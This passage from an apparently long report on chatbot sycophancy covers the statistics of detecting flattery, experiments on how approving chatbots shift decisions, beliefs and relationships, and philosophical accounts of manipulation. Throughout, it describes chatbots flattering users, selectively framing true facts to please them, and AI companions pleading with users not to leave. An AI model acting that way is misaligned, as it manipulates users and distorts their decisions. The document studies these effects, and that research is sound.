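The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt, and the 0.1 is the size of the tilt. If she asked about one decision a day, this would take more than six months.

| How often the tilted assistant encourages her | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
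| 90% | about 10 |

Halving a chatbot's bias roughly quadruples the number of exchanges needed to detect it.

The calculation assumes that she knows the honest rate, classifies every reply correctly and keeps a perfect count. It also assumes that the replies are independent and that the quality of her plans stays constant. Most of these assumptions make her task easier than it would be in practice. If she misjudged one reply in five, she would need about 540 exchanges. If she had to learn the honest rate by using an honest assistant as well, she would need about 390 exchanges with each.

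A company is in a much stronger position. Suppose half of a chatbot's users return on any given day, and a new version raises this to 50.5%. By the same standards of evidence, the company could detect the rise in an A/B test with about 157,000 users in each group. This assumes that it assigns users at random and counts each of them once, and that one user's return does not affect another's. A starting rate of 50% requires close to the largest groups. At 20%, about 101,000 users per group would be enough to detect the same half-point rise. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so two groups of 157,000 would make up about one user in 2,500, and the test could be completed in one day.

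The A/B test would show the company that people return more often, but not whether flattery is the reason. To check whether one version flatters more, the company could submit the same few hundred plans to both and count the encouraging replies in an afternoon. Users can't make this comparison because they don't have access to both versions, and the company would have to decide to make it.

Users can test a chatbot faster by asking about a plan they know is terrible, which an honest assistant should almost never endorse. If it did so by mistake 5% of the time, it would endorse two such plans in a row only once in 400 attempts, so the start-up owner's test can succeed in minutes. But the test would miss a chatbot that flatters people only about borderline plans, such as the café.

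Current chatbots may also tilt by more than ten points. In the tests by Naveed and Fain, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini validated users in 78% of its replies, while the version told to be objective did so in 50%. If 50% is the honest rate, which the experiment does not establish, a user could detect the difference in about 23 exchanges, though few users would think to count how often a chatbot validates them.

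### What users think causes the flattery

Many of the Reddit users had a theory about why ChatGPT flattered them. Some thought that OpenAI had made it agreeable on purpose to keep people using it, and one compared this to how social media companies hold people's attention. One pointed to instructions, reportedly given to GPT-4o, to match the user's "vibe". Others thought that ChatGPT had learned people-pleasing from human writing, or that users had caused the flattery by rewarding it. Noshin and colleagues estimated from a rough keyword count that users blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback in only about 0.05% of the discussion.

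Several of these theories are partly true, since ratings and return visits helped shape the April 2025 update, but the public evidence does not show that anyone asked for flattery. A user who suspects a commercial motive may be right in general and still be unable to tell whether a metric influenced a particular sentence. The company may not know either, because training adjusts the whole model at once and leaves no record of why any one phrase became more likely.

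People who overlook the role of training may also blame the wrong party. In Shi and colleagues' flattery scenario, six participants blamed the user, and one of them said that people trust chatbots too blindly.

### Whether awareness protects people

Recognising a manipulative technique usually put participants off in the study by Shi and colleagues. In the 310 cases where participants recognised one, they still preferred the reply that used it 57 times (18%). The share was higher for flattery (8 of 25) and much lower for product recommendations (1 of 31). One participant described the flattering reply as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

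These figures are approximate because the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports that 17 people recognised the flattery but bases the preference figure on 25, possibly because the interviewers explained each technique to anyone who had missed it. People can also prefer a reply without being swayed by it. One woman wanted the flattering IQ estimate because it gave her a definite number, but did not entirely believe it.

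Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 "dark patterns" in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Joshi and colleagues argue that such designs can work even on people who know they are talking to a chatbot, because the designs draw on ordinary social habits such as returning a kindness or warming to someone who seems friendly.

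This is plausible, but the report reviews earlier research and includes no experiment on awareness. A user could also know that they are talking to a machine and, as the students did, fail to notice that its latest reply is flattering.

Joshi and colleagues list sycophancy and "selective framing" as separate patterns. They define sycophancy as putting agreement before accuracy, which does not quite fit reply B because everything in it is true. Selective framing means stressing some information and playing down or omitting the rest, as reply B does with the café's savings. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria describes most of the patterns as "small and incremental aspects of each interaction" that add up.

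The distinction affects how much awareness can help. One Reddit user had learned to skip ChatGPT's compliments and go straight to the content. Doing the same with reply B would deal with its opening, but not with the way it plays down the shortfall. To correct for that, the café owner would have to know how much the shortfall mattered, which is what she had asked the chatbot.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She starts undecided about a question, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When it is being sycophantic,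 it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.

A user who took the chatbot to be impartial was easily misled. If it was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence, she became at least 99% confident of a falsehood in half the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but even the two measures together did not remove the problem. She still could not tell whether a supportive fact was typical of the evidence or had been picked to please her, and she had to estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was from the same conversation that was shaping her beliefs.

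A warning helps this ideal user a great deal, though. A standard probability theorem implies that if she starts undecided, and chatbots are on the whole as sycophantic as she expects, she will become 99% confident of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Real users seldom know this much about chatbots, and they do not reason perfectly.

Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose long conversations with chatbots led them into delusions. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot of telling them what they wanted to hear, but their delusions continued to worsen. The two cases became known because they went badly, so we can't infer from them how often such suspicion is enough to stop someone.

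## What repeated flattery does to beliefs, decisions and relationships

People who do not notice flattery may not be harmed by it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 on how sycophantic chatbots affect people seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from using different comparisons. Sycophantic chatbots look very harmful compared with critical ones and slightly harmful compared with neutral ones. An ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot can even improve people's decisions compared with no chatbot.

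### How often chatbots approve

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily chatbots endorse users' actions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, about 3,000 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer explicitly endorsed the person's action, explicitly rejected it or did neither.

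In their article's summary, Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which understates the result. According to the counts in an appendix to their preprint, 39% of the human answers that took a clear side endorsed the action, compared with an average of 87% for the models, a gap of about 48 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed people's actions more than twice as often as humans did.

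The percentages above leave out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. Across all answers, GPT-4o differed from human advisers mainly in how rarely it objected. It explicitly rejected the action in 2% of answers, compared with 19% for humans. The difference in explicit endorsement was fairly small, at 19% for GPT-4o and 12% for humans.

The models also sided with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had found at fault, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".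 Reddit's verdicts reflect the norms of one community, but the researchers report similar results using crowdworkers' judgements.

### Quarrels, apologies and the missing neutral chatbot

For their experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine that they had written one of four such posts. Each person read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. Another 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

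People who received approval felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and about 1 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1 to 1.5 points for the imagined disputes and half a point for the real ones. In messages to the other person, 75% of people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

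The chatbot's approval also improved people's opinion of it. In the live chats, they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They did not seem to think it was biased. Cheng and colleagues found remarks that the chatbot was objective, fair or neutral in 7% of people's written reflections on the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't count people who thought the chatbot was objective but didn't write that down.

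Approval swayed people's judgement just as much whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them. A friendlier tone also made no difference to how much approval swayed them.

These results are hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving version might have made people surer of themselves, or the disapproving one might have made them less sure. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that people often read neutral replies as approval.

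It is also unclear whose judgement was worse. In the imagined disputes, the forum had found the author at fault, so people who felt more in the right were probably moving away from a sensible verdict. But for the live chats, the researchers sought conflicts in which either side might have a good case, so a chatbot that condemned every user must have been unfair to some of them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which shares two authors with the earlier study, reports a later experiment that did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no less able to see the other person's side. The researchers measured different outcomes, so this result does not overturn the earlier one,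 but it suggests that criticism from the disapproving chatbot may have produced part of the earlier effect.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot, which is the comparison someone needs when deciding whether to consult one at all. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a taxpayer's bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One imitated the style of ordinary consumer products. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning.

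If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected this.

| | Considerations that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between opposite-leaning people, compared with no chat |
|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot | 62% | Narrower by 0.22 standard deviations |
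| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | No clear change (0.03 narrower) |

Without a chat, the gap was about one standard deviation, so the default chatbot narrowed it by roughly a fifth, even though the chatbot favoured the user's side. After using it, people also answered questions that had a correct solution more accurately, by 0.12 standard deviations. There was even weak evidence of the gap growing in only one of the 30 tasks, in which people said what they would pay for coffee.

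This is good evidence against the idea that every sycophantic chatbot drives people to extremes. Even slanted advice can help someone who would otherwise have had none. But the worry about optimising for approval is about what changes when developers make a chatbot more agreeable than it would otherwise be, and here the extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the narrowing. The researchers did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the default, so nobody knows how much more one would have helped.

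The content of the conversations seemed to matter more than their tone. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate each chat for its balance of arguments, its agreement with the user and its flattery. The balance of arguments best predicted how much people's decisions shifted, and flattery predicted it least. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no difference. For the café owner, it suggests that the compliment at the start of reply B matters less than how the reply treats her savings. Counting arguments would not reveal that treatment, however, because replies A and B both mention the shortfall once.

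Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to take their side and discount what chatbots say to allow for this. In their model, a user who correctly estimates the slant can recover the useful information, and only unexpected sycophancy is harmful. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, though other differences between the two groups may explain the correlation. But people became more confident in their decisions after talking to the default chatbot, including in matters of taste with no correct answer, so they did not discount everything it said.

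The researchers also sent the tasks' 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year from 2024 to 2026, which is not a statistically significant change. Competition does not appear to have made models steadily more sycophantic in this respect. The comparison covers only each model's first reply, so it could miss changes that develop during a long conversation.

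Most of the decisions involved small sums or hypothetical cases, and few touched on how people see themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on such matters, and politics is an obvious candidate. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. People also came to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and as better than average.

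These effects seem to require strong sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments, and that models explicitly instructed to agree or challenge shifted them only sometimes. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that more sycophantic personas changed people's opinions no more or less often than less sycophantic ones.

### How true statements can mislead a rational listener

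In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, selected true evidence misled even a perfect reasoner. The simulations provide what is needed to build a worked example of how this happens.

Suppose the café plan is either sound or unsound, and the owner thinks each equally likely. Any single fact about the plan has a 60% chance of being favourable if the plan is sound and a 40% chance if it is unsound. If she thinks the chatbot picks facts impartially and it mentions a favourable one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the plan is sound as

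(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Her confidence rises from 50% to 60%. But suppose the chatbot actually looks at two facts and mentions a favourable one whenever it can. If the plan is unsound, the chance that both facts are unfavourable is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chatbot still has something favourable to mention 64% of the time. If the plan is sound, it has something favourable 84% of the time. The same remark is then weaker evidence:

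(0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 0.57

Criticism from a flattering chatbot is stronger evidence of a fault than it appears, because the chatbot criticises only when it has nothing more favourable to say.

| The chatbot mentions | Confidence if she thinks it impartial | Confidence if she knows how it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable fact | 60% | 57% |
| An unfavourable fact | 40% | 31% |

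The errors in one exchange are small, but they add up. Suppose the plan is unsound, and she asks about it 100 times in the same hopeful way. On average the chatbot mentions 64 favourable facts and 36 unfavourable ones, all of them true. If she believes the chatbot is impartial, each favourable fact multiplies her odds that the plan is sound by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that the plan is sound once she has heard 12 more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, which takes about 43 exchanges on average. An impartial chatbot would have mentioned about 60 unfavourable facts, and she would have learned that the plan was unsound. She would also have learned this from the selective chatbot if she had known exactly how it chose which facts to mention.

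This example is simpler than the model of Chandra and colleagues, in which the user sometimes voices doubts and the chatbot supports those instead, so some simulated users settle on the truth and others on a falsehood. The researchers also tested a chatbot that sometimes invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users less often than one that invented evidence to please them, because the user's growing confidence did not affect what it said. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies misled users measurably more often than an impartial one.

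The calculation assumes that every reply contains new, independent evidence. A real café plan has only a few important facts, so hearing about the low rent for the tenth time should not make anyone more confident. Real users may also know roughly how chatbots behave, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Still, the students who did not notice a sycophantic chatbot's agreement while fixing programs did not correct for it.

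Batista and Griffiths reach a related result for chatbots that supply examples instead of facts. Imagine 100 people trying to guess a rule, 70 of whom favour one answer and 30 another. If a chatbot shows each person examples that fit their own guess, they all tend to grow more confident. But the examples depend on the guesses and not on the real rule, so on average the split stays at 70 to 30 and the group gets no closer to the right answer.

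To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, said how confident they were and received a new example from a chatbot.

| What the chatbot did | Share of people who found the rule |
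|---|---|
| Gave even numbers at random | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 does by default | 5.9% |

People using the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those using the chatbot told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the random group than any other, which could have inflated its success rate if those who quit were struggling. But even if every dropout is counted as a failure, about 25% of that group found the rule.

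People whom the chatbot praised found the rule at least as often as those who used the default version, so praise was not the main obstacle. A chatbot that always picks examples that contradict the user is also choosing evidence based on what the user thinks, and people found the rule about half as often with it as with random examples.

### Three weeks of flattery

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The longest, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran for three weeks in early 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do damage.

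At the end, people in the sycophantic group were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from their chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally satisfied.

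The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the study's four main outcomes: how understood by others people felt, how intellectually humble they were and how likely they were to think themselves better than average. The last result contrasts with what Rathje and colleagues found after much shorter conversations. The sycophantic group also spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and was no more certain of its views.

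Satisfaction may have fallen because people changed what they compared their relationships with. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The analysis cannot prove that the narrowing caused the fall, because the researchers did not separately control how understood people felt.

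Another of the paper's experiments, with 592 people, supports the same conclusion. After one conversation, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort than the neutral group did to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. These effects were small too, but they could matter for the café owner. If reply B leaves her feeling she has discussed the plan enough, she may not mention it to the friend who would have asked about her savings.

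In the final experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often cited its objectivity.

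This preference does not necessarily mean that people want ever more flattery, because the alternatives were a chatbot whose validating language the researchers had removed and one that argued with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default chatbot with a more sycophantic version, which participants rated slightly less useful and enjoyable. Naveed and Fain found much the same pattern.

### What could change over months

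Three weeks is too short to tell whether these effects grow, level off or fade. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted, so it does not seem to have built up gradually. Only the measure of how understood people felt by their chatbot rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group. If feeling understood by a chatbot makes other relationships seem less satisfying, the effect could keep growing, but people might equally get used to the flattery and stop valuing it.

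The chatbot in the three-week study kept nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas many commercial chatbots store information about their users. In a study of 38 users, models agreed with users more when given stored profiles of them, and OpenAI sometimes saw a similar effect from ChatGPT's memory. A chatbot with a record of the café owner's hopes from March could be more encouraging in June than one with no record of her.

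Experiments on this scale also cannot measure rare harms, such as the severe cases in Anthropic's disempowerment study or the mental health crises reported among ChatGPT users. A trial with a few hundred people in each group could find no average effect on well-being and still miss a serious danger to one user in ten thousand. Researchers would also be wrong to provoke such harm deliberately, so they will probably have to study it in records of real use, where they cannot choose who receives the flattery.

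Most of the outcomes were ratings or intentions, recorded soon after the conversation. Someone who says she won't apologise may do so a week later. Conlon and Schwardmann measured actual choices, and the default chatbot's effect did not change over ten decisions. But those decisions were unrelated, so a mistake in one could not affect the next. If reply B persuades the café owner to sign a lease, she will have less money and fewer options the next time she asks for advice.

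## What philosophers mean by manipulation, applied to a flattering chatbot

Suppose reply B, the gently encouraging answer about the café, leaves its reader slightly too confident. It gives the same facts as the blunter reply A, but adds praise and comfort and plays down the shortfall in her savings. Philosophers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether reply B manipulated her, because that depends on what manipulation is.

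Philosophers mostly start from the idea that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but that description also fits influence that few people would call manipulative. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview, for example, hopes to influence the interviewer, gives little evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day and forces nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, opens with Irving, who has failed to talk Tonya out of a plan by giving her reasons. He could instead charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. One could reasonably call any of these manipulation, so a good definition has to include them all while excluding cases like dressing smartly for an interview.

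### Influence that stays hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. On this account, someone can manipulate a person without saying anything false or leaving her worse off.

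Suppose a man plans to spend the evening drinking martinis, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads them and stays sober. The articles were accurate and he made the better choice, but if he found out that his friends had posted them to keep him sober, he would probably feel manipulated, because he had thought the decision was entirely his own. If his friends had told him to stay sober, he could have weighed their opinion along with everything else.

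The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She may see what he is doing, feel guilty anyway and cancel the trip. Klenk's second example is a marketing expert who knows why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products as she nears 30, but still begins to doubt that she should remain childless.

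Defenders of the hidden influence account can deny that these are cases of manipulation. They would say that if the daughter knows what her father is doing and could refuse, he has persuaded her with a bad reason, and that if she could not refuse, he has coerced her. This reply is consistent, but it excludes open guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which many people would count among the most typical manipulative tactics.

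Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. A patient on an operating table may be unaware of what a nurse is doing, but the nurse isn't manipulating the patient. Smokers don't know how, psychologically, a photograph of a diseased lung puts them off smoking. Defenders of the view that manipulation is hidden influence reply that smokers can guess roughly why the photograph is there, and that influence counts as hidden only when it defeats the ordinary assumptions people rely on.

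More fundamentally, Klenk objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the target's alertness. On this account, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride manipulates her if she misses it but not if she sees through it, although he does the same thing either way. The obvious remedy would then be to train customers to notice, when it might be better to restrain the salesman. Broadening the definition to include failed attempts would avoid this problem, but Susser and colleagues reserve the word for successful ones.

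To apply the account to reply B, we need to know what must stay hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. The café owner can see the compliment in reply B. But she asked whether she should go ahead, and she will probably assume that the reply gives each consideration the prominence it deserves. If the emphasis partly reflects what earlier users enjoyed reading, that assumption is wrong, and nothing in the reply tells her so. If she asked what the biggest risk is, the chatbot would probably name the shortfall, but she still would not learn why reply B mentioned it so briefly.

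On this account, reply B is manipulative for most readers, but not for a reader who knows that chatbots tend to encourage people and allows for it. A clear enough warning from the company might also stop the same reply from counting as manipulation, which is hard to accept if the warning leaves most readers just as overconfident as before.

### Influence that gets round reason

A second family of accounts focuses on the target's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) says the dominant view is that manipulators bypass or subvert people's ability to reason, and argues that this view is false.

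Taken literally, bypassing means influencing people without engaging their reasoning at all. One of Gorin's examples is a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. Subliminal advertising would also count if it worked the way people imagine. Reply B does not bypass reasoning in this sense, since its reader understands the facts, compares them and decides. But Tonya also keeps thinking under each of Irving's tactics, so this literal definition leaves out nearly all everyday manipulation.

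A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to people's feelings, and so does asking someone to imagine being treated the way she treats others. Neither is obviously manipulative, because feelings can inform judgement. Someone with eight months of savings for a business that usually needs a year or more has reason to be afraid, and if she isn't, she may not have understood the figures.

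The idea that manipulation subverts reason is more promising, and Gorin tests it on a case that closely resembles the café. A doctor has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment that she insists on having. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She finds this too risky and declines. She so values any chance of better health or a longer life that she would have accepted the treatment if he had told her the survival rate instead. The doctor has subverted her reasoning by preventing it from serving its purpose, which is to help her get what she wants.

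If the café owner would go ahead after reading reply B but not after reading reply A, the presentation has likewise decided something that the facts should have decided. Reply A may be the one that misleads her, since it puts the risk first and might scare a timid person off a sound plan. Gorin also describes a doctor who uses the same framing trick to help a severely depressed patient reach a decision that fits her own considered judgement. The framing makes up for the reasoning that her depression prevents. Reply B could help a timid café owner in much the same way, in which case, on the subversion view, it would manipulate a rash reader but not a timid one. Gorin disagrees about the timid reader, because he thinks this doctor does manipulate the patient, though he sees nothing wrong in it.

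Choosing the order of a chatbot's reply because it pleases people needs its own justification, though a developer might argue that no order can be manipulative because every reply has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of framing with the example of a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

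The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a test that allows for degrees. In the version Klenk quotes, influence becomes more manipulative the further it falls short of "sufficiently" engaging people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Reply B gives its reader the figures and two remedies to think about, but then invites her to stop thinking by telling her that her nerves are normal and that others were glad they took the step. By this test, the reply is slightly manipulative. Klenk objects that the test depends on a prior theory of how people may properly influence one another, and most of the difficulty does lie in deciding what counts as "sufficiently".

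Gorin's most awkward case for this family of accounts involves no flaw in anyone's reasoning. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You had good reason to trust him, yet if you later read his journal, you would conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

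If Gorin is right, people can manipulate one another by giving good reasons as well as bad ones. Even reply A could then be part of a manipulative scheme that no one could detect from the reply alone. For instance, a company might make its chatbot candid only so that users would later trust a recommendation the company had been paid to give.

### Trickery, and whose standards count

The philosopher Robert Noggle compares manipulation to adjusting someone's "psychological levers" in a 1996 paper, which Barnhill quotes at length in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. The three levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. People should attend to what is true and relevant, want what they think they have most reason to want, and have emotions that draw their attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move the levers away from these settings.

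On this account, appealing to emotion is not always manipulative. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that you will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, is moving you towards the ideal. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling and does not count it as manipulation. The same test applies to guilt. In Barnhill's examples, a father who makes his daughter feel guilty about embezzling money does not manipulate her, because she ought to feel guilty, but a father who makes his daughter feel guilty about a holiday does manipulate her if he thinks the guilt is excessive.

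In reply B, the relevant levers are attention and emotion. Every belief it encourages is true, but the shortfall may get less attention than it deserves. The owner's nervousness may also have kept the shortfall in her mind, in which case telling her that nerves are normal moves her away from the ideal. If she was much more nervous than the figures justified, the same reassurance moves her towards the ideal.

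For Noggle, the ideals that count are the influencer's own, which is why *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls his account influencer-centred. A clear advantage of this view is that a friend who says eight months of savings is plenty, and sincerely believes it, gives bad advice but doesn't manipulate anybody. But the view also makes it hard to call reply B manipulative. Somebody behind the reply would have to think that the shortfall deserved more attention than it got, and probably nobody at the company has ever thought about this café. Whether manipulation requires such a person is a separate dispute.

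Other philosophers use objective ideals. Reply B is then manipulative if the shortfall really does deserve more weight, whatever anyone at the company believes. A drawback is that the sincere but mistaken friend may then count as a manipulator too. Another option is to use the owner's own standards. By those standards, reply B serves her badly if she most fears losing her savings, but it may serve her well if she had already thought hard about the money and wanted encouragement to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill has suggested that people are inconsistent about whose ideals count when they use the word "manipulation".

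Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad, and shows why with two fictional conversations. In one, Dick Cheney flatters President George W. Bush by calling him the kind of man who makes tough decisions, and Bush, who is insecure and needs to feel tough, approves Cheney's policies. In the other, an adviser tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected, and he approves the same policies for that reason. Bush falls short of moral ideals both times, but Barnhill counts only the first conversation as manipulation.

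To explain the difference, Barnhill adds the condition that manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that typically are not in their interest, or are unlikely to be in the present situation. A patient who takes his heart medicine because a nurse flirts with him can still have been manipulated, because giving in to flirtation does not usually serve people well, even though it did this time. Barnhill also describes manipulation as playing on a weakness, which for flattery would be vanity, gullibility or perhaps insecurity.

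Whether an influence is manipulative also depends on what the person is deciding. Someone who bakes biscuits before a house viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener is manipulating them, because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A bakery that puts fresh biscuits by an open window is not manipulating passers-by, because the smell is a good reason to buy a biscuit. The comfort at the end of reply B is a poor reason to open a café but a good enough reason to enjoy a conversation, so the same closing sentence would be more suspect in a reply about a lease than in one about a bad day.

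Trickery accounts do not easily cover nagging, peer pressure and charm. A parent who finally buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may hold no false belief and feel nothing inappropriate. Noggle's most recent version (2025) defines manipulation more broadly, as getting someone to make a mistake, and counts giving in against your better judgement as a mistake. It is unclear whether nagging and peer pressure always work this way, since buying the phone is sometimes the best way to get some peace.

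### Pressure short of force

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course but feels intimidated, and takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so this falls short of coercion.

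Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, because a manipulator can also deceive or misdirect someone without pressuring them. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, ruins Othello by deceiving him.

Reply B exerts almost no pressure. The café owner can ignore its encouragement without penalty, and the chatbot has not hinted that it will be disappointed if she stays in her office job. The remark that plenty of people have been glad they took the step might make her feel a little timid by comparison, but that is much weaker than peer pressure. The AI companions that begged users not to leave fit this account much better.

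Some manipulation looks like trickery and some like pressure, so several philosophers define manipulation as influence that involves either one. This definition covers more cases but does not explain why a single word applies to both. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that no exact definition is possible, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Features that add to the resemblance include exploiting the person's psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the person does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

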